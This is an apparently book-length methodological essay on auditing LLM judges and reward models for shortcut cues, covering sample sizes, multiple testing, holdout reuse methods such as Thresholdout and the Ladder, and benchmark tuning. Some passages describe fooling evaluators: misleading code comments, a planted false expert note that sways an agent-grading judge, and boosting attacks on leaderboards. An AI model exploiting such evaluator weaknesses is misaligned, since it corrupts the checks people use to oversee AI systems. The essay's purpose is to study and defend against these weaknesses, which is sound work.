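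Careful lay readers wouldn't solve the problem either. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) reports that people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than from lawyers. The study didn't measure the advice's accuracy, so it can't show whether their preference was a mistake.

### Stating the intended quality and sampling cases

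Suppose a company wants an LLM judge to compare chatbots' answers to tenants' legal questions. It first has to write down what makes one answer better than another, because whether a preference is correct or a shortcut depends on that standard.

In law, people disagree even about whether a chatbot should give advice. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) tested 23 chatbots on 65 cases against the rules on practising law without a licence, under which they should give no legal advice. Even in immigration, the area with the lowest rate, 52% of responses contained legal advice. Under this standard, an automated judge should favour an answer that only refers the tenant to a lawyer. If the company wants answers that tenants can use right away, that preference could be a serious fault. The written standard should also name the features that the judge may consider,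 such as length when a tenant asks for detail.

The company then needs real cases, ideally a random sample of the questions tenants send, with answers from the chatbots it wants to compare. Other sources are easier to get but can distort the results. Wang and colleagues used synthetic prompts because they found it hard to extract clean topics from public chat logs, and acknowledge that real users may ask different things. The Stanford dataset starts from each forum's 1,000 highest-scoring posts and adds similar ones, so it overrepresents popular questions. People also wrote all of its answers. A judge's preference for formal language might decide many comparisons between Reddit comments but very few between chatbots that all write formally.

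A random sample keeps the natural mix of easy and close decisions, which strongly affects how often a cue changes the verdict. The auditor can oversample rare but serious cases, such as a tenant with an eviction hearing the next day, as long as the final average weights them by how often they actually occur. All answers to one question should go either into the discovery corpus or into the audit set. Otherwise, a peculiarity of one question could lead the auditor to suspect a cue and then seem to confirm it.

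### Choosing the reference standard

An auditor can measure an evaluator's reliance on a cue without a reference standard, by changing the cue and checking whether the verdict changes. The auditor needs a reference standard to decide whether the verdict should have changed or to count the evaluator's errors.

Checkable answers are the best standard where they exist, because they don't depend on anyone's taste. But a statute may settle how many days a landlord has to return a deposit without settling whether a tenant should sue over a small sum. An audit that uses only checkable questions therefore leaves out much of what the judge will grade.

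Expert labels can cover the rest, but experts disagree. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), human experts comparing chatbot answers agreed with each other 81% of the time excluding ties and 63% including them. Agreement can be much lower on subjective questions. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 online participants compare the quality of arguments, and two raters agreed only 56% of the time. When agreement is that low, a single rater's label is weak evidence, so the auditor needs several raters per pair and should keep their individual votes, not just the majority.

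Label errors also limit an evaluator's measured accuracy. If a judge is right on 95% of pairs and the labels are wrong on 10%, independently of the judge's mistakes, the measured accuracy is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 86%.

Rechecking the pairs that good evaluators get wrong is an efficient way to look for bad labels. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) did this with the 50 RewardBench tasks that its ten best reward models missed most often. Three doctoral students labelled each task, with 98% agreement. That is reassuring, but one disagreement in 50 is compatible with an error rate of up to about one in ten on such tasks.

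A stronger LLM judge is by far the cheapest standard. Wang and colleagues expected the choice of judge to matter little if the judge was capable and aligned. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) partly supports this. Three LLM judges checked the same answers for inappropriate agreement with the user and flagged 42.1%, 32.2% and 30.6% of them, but they all found the same direction of difference between preferred and rejected answers. An auditor could therefore use one of them to find the direction of a cue's effect, but should be wary of its estimate of the size.

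Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, combined eight LLM judges by majority vote. On two held-out measures, the vote matched the human choice between A, B and a tie in 47.9% and 50.4% of cases, compared with 48.1% and 50.3% for the best single judges. Voting removes errors the judges make independently, so the lack of improvement suggests they shared many of their errors. A small model trained on human preferences did better than the vote.

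For the tenants' questions, I would be tempting fate to rely on any one of these.

The company can check deadlines and amounts against statutes and have housing lawyers make the judgment calls. It should use a stronger judge model only after comparing that model's judgments with the lawyers' on a random part of the set.

### Writing the pairs

The auditor can now write pairs for each named cue. Suppose the cue is a formal tone, and the law gives a landlord 30 days to return a deposit. The table shows the kinds of pairs the set needs.

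| Kind of pair | One answer | Other answer | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 30 days, plain | 30 days, formal | no preference |
| Conflict | 30 days, plain | 60 days, formal | 30 days |
| Reversed conflict | 30 days, formal | 60 days, plain | 30 days |
| Legitimate use (tenant wants a formal letter) | plain letter | formal letter | formal letter |

The counterfactual pairs measure reliance on a cue and need the safeguards described earlier, such as neutral rewrites and more than one rewriting model. The auditor should also check that the original answer doesn't already contain the cue. Wang and colleagues used unedited answers as the versions without the cue. This works for triple spaces, which none of the originals had, but 33% of the originals already contained another of their cues, praise for a conspiracy theorist's vigilance. When both versions contain the cue,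 the measured effect will be too small.

The conflict pairs show whether relying on the cue leads to wrong verdicts. If a judge picks the right answer in 95% of cases when that answer is formal, and in 80% when the wrong answer is formal, moving the formal tone to the wrong answer lowers accuracy by 15 points. Both versions should use the same cases, so that a difference in difficulty can't cause the gap.

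Conflict cases are useful even for judges that can check facts themselves. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judges that inspected a database after an AI agent had moved its contents. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but one had also received a false note from a supposed expert, and it judged that the agent had failed. This is a single example, but it shows that a judge can find the right evidence and still follow the cue.

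Pairs in which the cue legitimately matters guard against overcorrection. A judge trained to ignore tone completely would score perfectly on the first three rows, but it would also fail to penalize a casual letter when the tenant asked for a formal one.

### How many pairs are enough

For a counterfactual pair, an indifferent judge should choose the version with the cue half the time. The number of pairs needed to distinguish a true win rate $p$ from 50% is approximately

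$$n = \frac{\left(0.5\,z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

Here $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, which limits false alarms to one in twenty, and $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84 for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a win rate of 60%, the numerator is about 1.94 and the denominator is 0.01, which gives 194 pairs.

| True win rate | Pairs needed |
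|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

Detecting a win rate half as far from 50% takes roughly four times as many pairs, so the auditor has to decide in advance how small an effect matters. If the observed win rate is exactly 50% on 194 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 57%. The judge could still be biased, with a true win rate of 55%, for example.

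The formula assumes that every pair produces a choice. If the judge declares a tie on 40% of pairs and the auditor tests only the remaining verdicts, the auditor needs about 323 pairs to get 194 choices.

The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent, which they often aren't. The audit of legal chatbots produced 26,910 responses from only 65 cases, so they contain much less information about legal questions in general than 26,910 independent responses would. With $m$ pairs per case and a correlation of $\rho$ between verdicts on the same case, the auditor should multiply $n$ by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. Three pairs per case with a correlation of 0.5 double the requirement from 194 to 388 pairs. Showing one pair in both orders helps cancel position bias, but it still counts as one pair.

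For a reward model, the auditor tests the average difference in score instead. The test needs about $7.85\,(s/d)^2$ prompts, where $d$ is the smallest difference worth detecting and $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences, so 64 prompts are enough to detect an average difference of about 0.35 standard deviations. A narrow set can therefore be fairly small if the cue has a strong and consistent effect.

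### Why a collection of failures can't give an error rate

An audit set can be filled with cases that are known to fool evaluators. Lai and colleagues used BiasScope to build a set of this kind, JudgeBench-Pro, as a harder benchmark than JudgeBench. They made ten versions of each of JudgeBench's 620 pairs, adding a different cue to the wrong answer each time. Qwen3-32B judged all 6,200 versions in both orders, and Lai and colleagues kept only the 1,341 that it got wrong both times. Human reviewers then removed 163 pairs in which the two answers had the same outcome, leaving 1,178.

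The table gives the error rates of five other judges.

| Judge | JudgeBench | JudgeBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4% | 67.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 27.4% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4% | 47.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 11.9% | 20.4% |

These figures show that weaknesses found through one model often affect others, but they don't measure how often the cues cause errors. The final set contains only versions that Qwen3-32B failed in both orders, so that model's error rate is 100% there, compared with about 22% on all 6,200 versions. Other judges' rates will also be too high to the extent that they make the same mistakes. For example, a judge that errs on 70% of the versions Qwen3-32B failed and 25% of the rest would have an error rate of 70% on the final set but only about 35% on all 6,200.

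The filter also selects difficult questions. If Qwen3-32B already got an original pair wrong, it would probably get many of the ten versions wrong too, even if the cues had no effect. The rise from JudgeBench to JudgeBench-Pro therefore combines the effect of the cues with the effect of a change in difficulty. Running the judges on the original versions of the same 1,178 pairs would separate these effects.

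The filter also affects comparisons between judges, since a judge that shares Qwen3-32B's weaknesses will look worse than one with different weaknesses. On reasoning questions, Doubao's error rate fell from 5.3% on JudgeBench to 2.0% on JudgeBench-Pro. A set built from Doubao's failures might rank the judges differently.

Such a set is still useful as a stress test, especially for checking whether a fix has removed a known weakness. To estimate an error rate as well, the auditor can add a random sample of the cases the filter rejected. For JudgeBench-Pro, that could mean keeping all 1,341 failures and drawing 500 of the other 4,859 versions. Each of the 500 would count 9.7 times in the average.

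This gives the error rate on answers with an added cue. To find the rate in ordinary use, the auditor also needs to know how often the cue favours the worse answer in real comparisons. If the cue favours the worse answer in 10% of comparisons, and makes a correct verdict wrong in 20% of those, it causes errors in 2% of all comparisons.

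## Keeping the audit set from being overfitted

Even if an auditor doesn't use the audit set to search for cues, it can give misleading results if the auditor tests many cues at once or uses one result to decide what to try next. Developers can also undermine an audit set by tuning or training an evaluator on it.

### Testing many cues at once

If an auditor tests 200 cues at the 5% level and none affects the evaluator, 10 will still pass on average. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates this with a cartoon in which testing enough colours of jelly beans eventually links one to acne. If the auditor retests the 10 cues on fresh data, about 0.5 will pass again on average, so roughly two in five such audits would still confirm at least one cue that has no effect.

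With a Bonferroni correction, each of the 200 cues has to be significant at the 0.025% level (5% divided by 200). This keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%, but makes real effects harder to detect.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It limits the average share of false findings among the cues that pass, which suits a search whose results will be tested again. A cue's p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the cue has no effect. With $m$ tests, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05\,k/m$, and keeps the cues with the $k$ smallest p-values.

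The table applies both methods to ten cues. Four of the ten had p-values above 0.2, so it leaves them out.

| p-value | Limit for this rank | Passes uncorrected | Passes Bonferroni (0.005) | Passes Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.004 | 0.010 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.016 | 0.015 | yes | no | yes |
| 0.019 | 0.020 | yes | no | yes |
| 0.030 | 0.025 | yes | no | no |
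| 0.041 | 0.030 | yes | no | no |

The third cue misses its own limit but still passes, because the fourth meets its limit and the procedure keeps everything above it. (The standard guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related.)

Split-sample replication means searching one part of the data and retesting the findings on another. Ravuru and Srivastava did this with their text patterns, using Benjamini–Hochberg for the first test. Suppose 5 of the 200 cues are real and each test detects a real cue 80% of the time. The test on the discovery corpus will flag about 4 real cues and 10 useless ones. After a retest at the 5% level, about 3 real cues and 0.5 useless ones will remain. The retest removes most of the false findings, but the two stages together miss about two of the five real cues.

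### Keeping related items together

Retesting on separate data works only if the data really are separate. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) examined a popular collection of real and fake news articles on which classifiers routinely score above 98%. After an ordinary random split, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set.

Removing the duplicates and other obvious cues, such as the name of the news agency, made little difference. A simple model still had an F1 score of 0.98 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). All the genuine articles came from one agency, so the model could still recognize them by its house style, and a random split put that style in both halves.

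Verma then trained the model on some topics and tested it on others, and its F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.81. Most of that drop came from a different proportion of fake articles in the test set. With the proportions matched, F1 was 0.94. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, scored 0.9995 on validation data from its training topics but only 0.69 on the matched test. On a separately built collection of political claims, none of the models ranked true and false claims much better than chance.

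In their study of news classifiers, Ravuru and Srivastava split the data row by row, balancing only the labels. A pattern peculiar to one source of text could therefore have appeared in both parts and passed both tests. A random split can mislead someone auditing an evaluator in the same way.

The split between discovery and audit data should therefore keep together all answers to one question, rewrites of an answer, near-identical questions and posts from the same source. For the company grading answers to tenants' questions, that might mean removing every housing question from the discovery corpus. If the auditor also wants to know whether a cue matters beyond the topics already searched, some topics should appear only in the audit set.

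### Choosing the next test after seeing the last result

Reusing an audit set adaptively, by choosing each new test based on earlier results, can overfit it much faster than running a long list of tests fixed in advance. For example, if 1,000 items are each labeled A or B by a coin flip, no rule can predict the labels, so every rule has a true accuracy of 50%.

Someone could write 501 rules that guess at random and ask for each rule's accuracy on the 1,000 items. By luck, about half would score slightly above 50% and the others slightly below. Reversing the answers of every rule that scored below 50% would raise the average score to about 51.3%. A majority vote of all 501 rules would then be right about 71% of the time on these items, but only 50% of the time on new ones.

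The analyst sees only the scores, never the labels, but the rules' small advantages add up in a majority vote. On a typical item, about 257 of the 501 rules give the right answer, which is 6 more than a majority needs. That count varies by about 11 from item to item, so the vote is correct on roughly 71% of items. With only 101 rules, it would still be correct on about 60%.

A Bonferroni correction can't fix this. A score of 71% on 1,000 items is more than 13 standard errors above chance, so it would easily pass a correction for 502 tests. But there were $2^{501}$ ways to choose which rules to reverse, and the analyst used the scores to pick one. A correction for only the tests the analyst ran leaves out those the analyst would have run if the scores had been different.

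The example is a variant of the "boosting attack" that *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) uses to test leaderboards for machine learning competitions. A developer who tries hundreds of changes to a judge's prompt, keeps the ones that score better on the audit set and combines them is following much the same procedure without meaning to. The inflation would usually be smaller, because similar prompts tend to make the same mistakes.

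Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, produced the same problem with an ordinary-looking analysis. They generated 10,000 training items and 10,000 held-out items, each with 10,000 random features and a random label. They kept features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in each, then combined the strongest 500 in a simple vote. Its accuracy was over 63% on the held-out items, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. The held-out accuracy was worthless as a measurement because they had used the same data to select the features.

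### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout that answers an analyst's questions while revealing as little as possible about the held-out data. The analyst can ask for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, such as a judge's error rate when answers contain a certain cue. The algorithm has a threshold $T$, a noise level and a budget $B$. For each question it does the following:

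1. It computes the average on the analyst's own data, $E_t$, and on the held-out set, $E_h$.
2. It checks whether $|E_h - E_t|$ is larger than $T$ plus some random noise.
3. If the difference is smaller, it returns $E_t$. The analyst already knew that number, so the only new information is that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the difference is larger, it returns $E_h$ plus fresh noise and reduces the budget by one.
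5. Once the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

For example, suppose the threshold is 4 points and a judge's error rate is 30% on the analyst's data. If the rate on the held-out set is 31%, the algorithm will normally return 30%. If it is 38%, the algorithm will normally return a value close to 38% and deduct from the budget. An analyst can therefore ask a huge number of questions, as long as few of them reveal a mismatch between the two sets.

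Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the experiment with random features. In a second experiment, where 20 of the features were related to the label, it also let the analyst find a good classifier. But the held-out set in each experiment had 10,000 items, and the settings were looser than the proof requires.

The proof gives no useful protection for an audit set of ordinary size. Suppose an auditor wants to ask 100 questions, allows 10 mismatches, and wants every answer to be within 10 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. The theorem then requires about 14 million items. If the auditor had fixed all 100 questions in advance, a standard bound would require about 415, and using a new set of 415 items for every question would take only 41,500. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in the proof aren't meant for direct use, so the true requirement is probably far lower,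 but the theorem doesn't show how much lower.

A small audit set also wastes the budget. With 500 held-out items and an error rate near 50%, the standard error from sampling is about 2.2 points. On about one question in 14, the difference between the two sets would then exceed a 4-point threshold by chance, even before the algorithm adds noise. A broad discovery corpus uses up more of the budget, because a judge's error rate on general chat may really differ from its rate on tenants' questions. Each real difference uses as much of the budget as an overfitted result. An auditor who wants to use Thresholdout should therefore take the comparison data from the same domain as the audit set.

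### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for the narrower task of tracking the best score so far. In an audit, it could track the best score across successive attempts to repair a judge.

The algorithm measures each new version's error rate on the held-out set and compares it with the best published rate. If the new rate is lower by more than a fixed step, the algorithm publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the published rate. Suppose the step is 2 points and the published rate is 30%. For a version with an error rate of 29.2%, the algorithm repeats 30%, so the developer doesn't learn whether the version was slightly better or much worse. For a version with an error rate of 27.5%, it publishes 28% and compares later versions with that rate.

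This blocks the boosting attack, which depends on learning about tiny differences. With a step of 2 points, the published rate can improve at most about 50 times however many versions people submit, so there are relatively few sequences of answers that the developer could see. Blum and Hardt use this to show that, after $t$ submissions on $n$ items with step size $\eta$, the chance that the published rate is wrong by more than $\varepsilon + \eta$ is at most

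$$\exp\big(-2\varepsilon^2 n + (1/\eta + 2)\log(4t/\eta) + 1\big)$$

The guarantee is weak for a small audit set. With 1,000 items and 100 submissions, even the best step size guarantees only that the published rate is within about 33 percentage points of the true rate, at 95% confidence. If the 100 versions were fixed in advance, the error would be at most about 6 points at the same confidence.

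The Ladder does much better in practice than this worst case suggests. Blum and Hardt ran the boosting attack on 4,000 random labels. An ordinary leaderboard gave a strongly inflated score, while the Ladder's score was about as accurate as expected for the best of that many random guesses. Their version replaced the fixed step with one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. This corresponds to a significance level of about 15% with no correction for repeated testing, so it is a rule of thumb rather than a proper test.

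On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition, the Ladder gave nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. The competitors had hardly overfitted, so this shows that the Ladder does little harm, but not that it was needed. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who only check whether their latest version clearly beats the previous best are already doing roughly what the Ladder does.

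A single developer can get around the Ladder by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, and with the inverse cube of the allowed error. Teams that share one audit set and exchange what they learn would cause the same problem.

### Pass or fail on a small set

A simpler method, suited to audits with only a few hundred pairs, is to tell the auditor only whether each cue passed. Dwork and colleagues analyse a general version called SparseValidate, which limits both the number of questions and the number of positive answers.

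Each pass-or-fail answer at most doubles the number of tests the auditor might run next, so ten questions asked one after another can lead to at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different tests. A Bonferroni correction for all 1,023 covers every sequence of tests the auditor could have run.

The table shows how many counterfactual pairs this requires. It uses the earlier formula and assumes that the cue's true win rate is 60%, with an 80% chance of detecting each real cue.

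| Plan | Tests to correct for | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| One cue named in advance | 1 | 194 |
| 10 cues named in advance | 10 | about 330 |
| 200 cues named in advance | 200 | about 500 |
| 10 cues chosen one after another | 1,023 | about 600 |
| 20 cues chosen one after another, stopping at the third pass | 1,350 | about 610 |

Choosing ten cues adaptively is practical because it takes less than twice as many pairs as naming them in advance. But the guarantee holds only if the auditor sees nothing except the verdict on each cue. Reporting each cue's win rate, or letting someone read the pairs that changed the verdict, would create far more than 1,023 paths.

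In the table, testing 10 cues on the audit set instead of 200 requires about 170 fewer pairs, so the search should narrow the list first.

### How BiasScope reused its test data

BiasScope has none of these protections. It selects cues on JudgeBench without a significance test and reports their effects on the same 620 pairs.

If rewriting an answer without adding a cue would flip 20% of the verdicts, as assumed before, a cue must raise Qwen3-8B's error rate by about 4.8 points to pass a one-sided Bonferroni correction for 14 tests. In their results, nine of the 14 cues did. Elaboration raised it by 10.1 points and accuracy by 9.7, so chance can't explain those. The other five cues (action, formatting, numbers, stereotypes and moral licensing) raised it by 0.4 to 4.2 points. A proper correction would also count the candidates that BiasScope tested and discarded, so even nine may be slightly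 too many.

The reuse is also adaptive, because cues that pass in one round help generate the candidates for the next. The results on the 620 pairs therefore affect what BiasScope tests on them later. The effect is probably modest here, because most of the cues appear in the first round.

Lai and colleagues also tried to show that the cues are real by training judges to resist them. They added discovered cues to the rejected answers in a preference dataset, trained two judges on it and measured their errors on RewardBench. The Mistral judge's error rate fell from 14.3% to 13.3%, and the Llama judge's from 21.5% to 20.3%. Training on the unmodified dataset had raised the rates to 20.6% and 23.2%, so adding the cues helped. But BiasScope had found the cues on RewardBench, so the judges may have improved only on that benchmark's particular weaknesses.

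BiasScope could have split JudgeBench, selecting cues on 310 of the questions and reporting their effects on the other 310, with no extra rewriting. The measurements would have been less precise, with a typical chance variation of 2.5 points instead of 1.8, but selection would not have inflated them.

### Evaluators tuned to the benchmark

An auditor can follow every rule and still get a misleading result if the evaluator's developer has already used the same items. This risk is especially high with public benchmarks, because developers use RewardBench scores to choose between versions of a reward model, and some of the benchmark's items, or close variants of them, may be in the training data.

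*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested how well high scores on RewardBench survive small changes to the text. It applied 28 transformations, such as paraphrasing, typing errors, extra quotation marks and renamed variables in code, none of which should have changed which answer was better. It tested ten leading reward models, the best of which scored 95% or more on the original benchmark. Accuracy fell across the board, in some cases to below chance. The highest-scoring of the seven conventional reward models lost first place after 18 of the 28 transformations.

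The mathematics questions contain a perfect shortcut cue, because every correct solution has its final answer in a box and every wrong solution has it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%, so its original score had come partly from the box. An ordinary held-out sample of the same benchmark would not have revealed this, because the cue is in every item.

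These drops don't prove that developers tuned the models to RewardBench, because some of the transformations are adversarial. One adds the comment "bad" after each line of correct code and "good" after each line of wrong code, and another encodes the prompt by shifting each letter along the alphabet. A model with no exposure to the benchmark might also fail on these.

Wu and colleagues' own experiment supports that explanation. They trained a reward model on HelpSteer2, a dataset of open-ended conversations, and it also lost accuracy. They then trained a second version to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. The table shows the ordinary version's accuracy and how much accuracy each version lost.

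| Part of RewardBench | Original accuracy | After changes | Drop (points) | Drop with paraphrase training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 | 7.9 |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 | 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 | 15.8 |

So a reward model can lose 9 to 21 points on slightly different text even if it was never trained on the benchmark's items. A RewardBench score therefore overstates the model's reliability on such text, though the results don't show how much of the gap comes from tuning. The ten models date from early 2025 or before, so the exact figures don't describe current ones.

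To check whether an evaluator has been tuned to a benchmark, an auditor can write new items in the same format and of similar difficulty, then compare the evaluator's accuracy on the old and new items. A tuned evaluator should do worse on the new items, while one that is merely brittle should do about equally well on both. The risk of tuning is also a good reason to keep the audit set private. Sending the set to a hosted judge still exposes the questions and answers to the provider, though not the labels.

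### A pre-registered audit of essay scoring

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) shows how an audit with a fixed plan works and where it can still go wrong. In the study, 12 LLM judges scored 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. Sunkavalli wrote down the hypotheses, the rules for deciding them and the planned analyses before the main data collection, and listed later departures from the plan in an appendix.

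One hypothesis concerned severity, a judge's tendency to give low or high marks overall. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the average marks of the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points for the same essays. To test whether correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with human graders, Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on a random half of the essays, subtracted it from that judge's marks on the other half, and ranked the judges again.

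Sixteen of the 66 pairs of judges changed places. To check whether chance could explain these reversals, Sunkavalli had planned a permutation test, which shuffles the severity corrections among the judges many times and records the largest reversal in each shuffle. In 95% of shuffles, the largest reversal was below 0.107 on the scale of agreement. The largest real one was 0.029, so Sunkavalli reported that the hypothesis had failed. Comparing the largest real reversal with the largest chance reversals corrects for all 66 comparisons at once and, unlike a Bonferroni correction, takes into account that they involve the same 12 judges. However, the test could only have detected reversals above about 0.11, so smaller ones may exist.

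Fixing the analysis plan in advance doesn't make a poor comparison valid. Another hypothesis was that LLM judges show more "halo" than trained people, meaning that their general impression of an essay affects their marks for specific qualities such as grammar and argument. By the planned measure, the judges' average halo exceeded that of the human graders by 0.116, just above the required margin of 0.10. But the judges had marked Portuguese essays and the people English ones. When Sunkavalli later had the judges mark the same English essays, none of them showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human graders. Sunkavalli admits that this extra check might not have been run if the hypothesis had failed, and treats the question as unresolved.

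The plan also had gaps. It predicted that judges would be as accurate as a second human grader, but didn't specify on how many of the four sets of English essays this had to hold. The best judge was that accurate on one set. Sunkavalli counted this as a failure, which seems right, but an author who wanted a positive result could have claimed one. An auditor testing a cue with three rewriting models should likewise decide beforehand how many must show the effect.

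The evidence that Sunkavalli wrote the plan before collecting the data is weaker than it could be. Sunkavalli kept the dated record in a repository the author controlled, and uploaded the plan to a public registry only after collecting the data. The digital fingerprint shows that the uploaded file matches the one in that record, but not when Sunkavalli wrote it. Registering the plan with a third party before collecting the data would have settled this at no cost.

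Both collections of essays were public, and the English one had been online since 2012, so the judges might have been trained on them. To check, Sunkavalli gave each judge the first 150 words of an essay, asked it to continue, and measured how closely the continuation matched the real text. Sunkavalli compared these results with those for synthetic essays written after the judges' training. The test flagged none of the 22 combinations of judge and collection. Sunkavalli rightly calls it a weak test, because a model could have learned from the essays and their marks without being able to reproduce the essays word for word.

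Judges can also change during an audit. The provider withdrew one of the 12 judges between the Portuguese and English stages, and newer versions of the same models shifted the average mark by up to 133 points. Sunkavalli had each judge mark 12 fixed essays at intervals to detect such changes. Auditors should name the exact version of the evaluator in their plan and shouldn't assume that a result for one version holds for the next.

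### Working rules for an audit set

Before opening the audit set, the auditor should write down each cue, the instructions for adding it, how reliance on it will be measured, and the smallest effect that matters. The plan should also state the number of tests and the correction for multiple testing. Wang and colleagues, for example, fixed the list of 17 cues in their evolutionary search before the final test.

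Someone other than the developer should run the queries on the audit set, log each one, and return only as much information as the plan allows. Anyone who needs to explore can read as many items as they like in a separate working set from the same domain.

The auditor opens the final set only once, after the evaluator and the list of cues are fixed. If the developer changes the evaluator because of a disappointing result, the same items can no longer be used to measure how well the new version generalizes. They are still useful in the discovery corpus, but the next test needs new items.

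Collecting several batches at the start is therefore worthwhile. An auditor with 1,000 independent pairs per cue could divide them into three sealed batches of about 330. By the calculation above, each batch could test ten cues named in advance, with a good chance of detecting a win rate of 60%. The developer would then have two chances to repair the evaluator before the auditor had to collect more data.

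## Choosing which data to collect first and combining the results

Few auditors have the resources to collect both a large discovery corpus and a large audit set, so it matters which data they collect first. Broad data can reveal more cues, but a preference that appears on only one kind of prompt is easier to detect in data limited to that kind.

### What more data adds to a search

Lai and colleagues tested whether a larger corpus yields more cues by running BiasScope on a quarter, half, three quarters and all of RM-Bench, a benchmark of about 9,000 preference pairs. To save computing time, they ran only one round of the search, because the first round had largely determined the final number of cues in their main experiments. The table shows how many cues the search kept.

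| Judge | 25% of data | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 12 | 18 | 20 | 27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 19 | 20 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 | 18 | 18 | 22 |

The search kept 1.6 to 2.3 times as many cues with all of the data as with a quarter of it. For Llama, half the data gave 19 of the 21 cues, but for Mistral, the last quarter of the data added seven.

An unknown number of these cues are false positives, because BiasScope keeps any cue that raises the error rate at all. A larger corpus gives the teacher more mistakes to explain, so it proposes more candidates and more of them pass by chance. The counts could rise like this even if every real cue had turned up in the first quarter. Retesting Mistral's 27 cues on new questions with a significance test would give a better estimate of how many are real.

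The experiment also varied only the amount of data. Lai and colleagues took all four samples from one benchmark, a sensible control to keep differences in content from affecting the counts. The result therefore supports collecting more answers, but it doesn't show whether collecting more kinds of answers would help.

The better argument for variety is that nobody knows in advance which prompts will reveal a cue. Wang and colleagues, for example, found the triple-space cue through one typing error in an answer about politics, although the cue clearly affected scores in 18 of their 20 topics. An auditor who searched only workplace emails could easily have missed it.

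### How averaging hides local cues

Averaging over mixed prompts makes a preference limited to one topic harder to detect, which is why Wang and colleagues searched one topic at a time. Suppose a judge prefers lists in 70% of pairs on how-to questions and has no preference elsewhere. If how-to questions make up a tenth of the corpus, the overall win rate for lists is 52%. Distinguishing that rate from 50% takes about 4,900 mixed pairs, while detecting the 70% rate takes only 47 how-to pairs. The mixed set would contain about 490 how-to pairs, which is more than enough if the auditor analyses them separately.

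Preferences that point in opposite directions on different tasks are even easier to miss, because they can cancel out in an average. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had judges compare markdown answers (with headings, bullets and bold text) with plain prose versions of the same content. The score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. GPT-4o averaged +0.10, which looks almost neutral, but it scored +0.40 on factual questions and −0.45 on creative writing.

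Each topic had only ten questions, judged in both orders, so chance could typically move a topic's score by 0.2 to 0.3. But all five judges had their lowest score on creative writing, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although the judges all saw the same ten questions.

However, starting narrow can miss cues because someone has to choose the topics. Wang and colleagues, for example, couldn't find a cue that matters only in a topic they left off their list.

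An auditor can reasonably start by collecting a few hundred real prompts from the intended use to learn which kinds occur and how often. The next step is to build a broad corpus with enough prompts of each kind, then search for cues across the whole corpus and within each kind. The audit pairs come last because expert labels are expensive and the auditor needs to know which cues to write into the pairs. An auditor who already suspects a cue in a particular domain can skip the broad search and test that cue directly, but will learn nothing about other cues.

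### Screening before the audit

Dropping weak candidates early saves a lot of audit data. With a Bonferroni correction and an 80% chance of detecting each real cue, finding a 60% win rate takes about 423 pairs per cue when the audit tests 50 cues and about 289 when it tests 5, so the total falls from about 21,000 pairs to about 1,450.

Most of this saving comes from testing fewer cues, and only a little from the looser threshold. The auditor can test many cues on the same questions by writing them into the answers, so screening reduces the number of tenants' questions needed only from 423 to 289. Screening therefore reduces rewriting and judging far more than it reduces case collection.

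Screening can also discard real cues. Suppose 5 of the 50 cues are real, each with a true win rate of 60%. The auditor tries every cue on 100 pairs from a working set and keeps those the evaluator prefers in at least 56. About 82% of the real cues and 14% of the useless ones will pass, which leaves roughly four real cues and six useless ones. Testing these ten takes about 330 audit pairs each. Both stages together use about 8,300 pairs, compared with 21,000 without screening, but the audit would confirm an average of about 3.3 of the five real cues instead of 4.

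The working set should come from the same domain as the audit set, because otherwise the screen may discard cues that matter only in that domain. Wang and colleagues screened within each topic and reduced about 6,400 candidates to the 17 in their final test.

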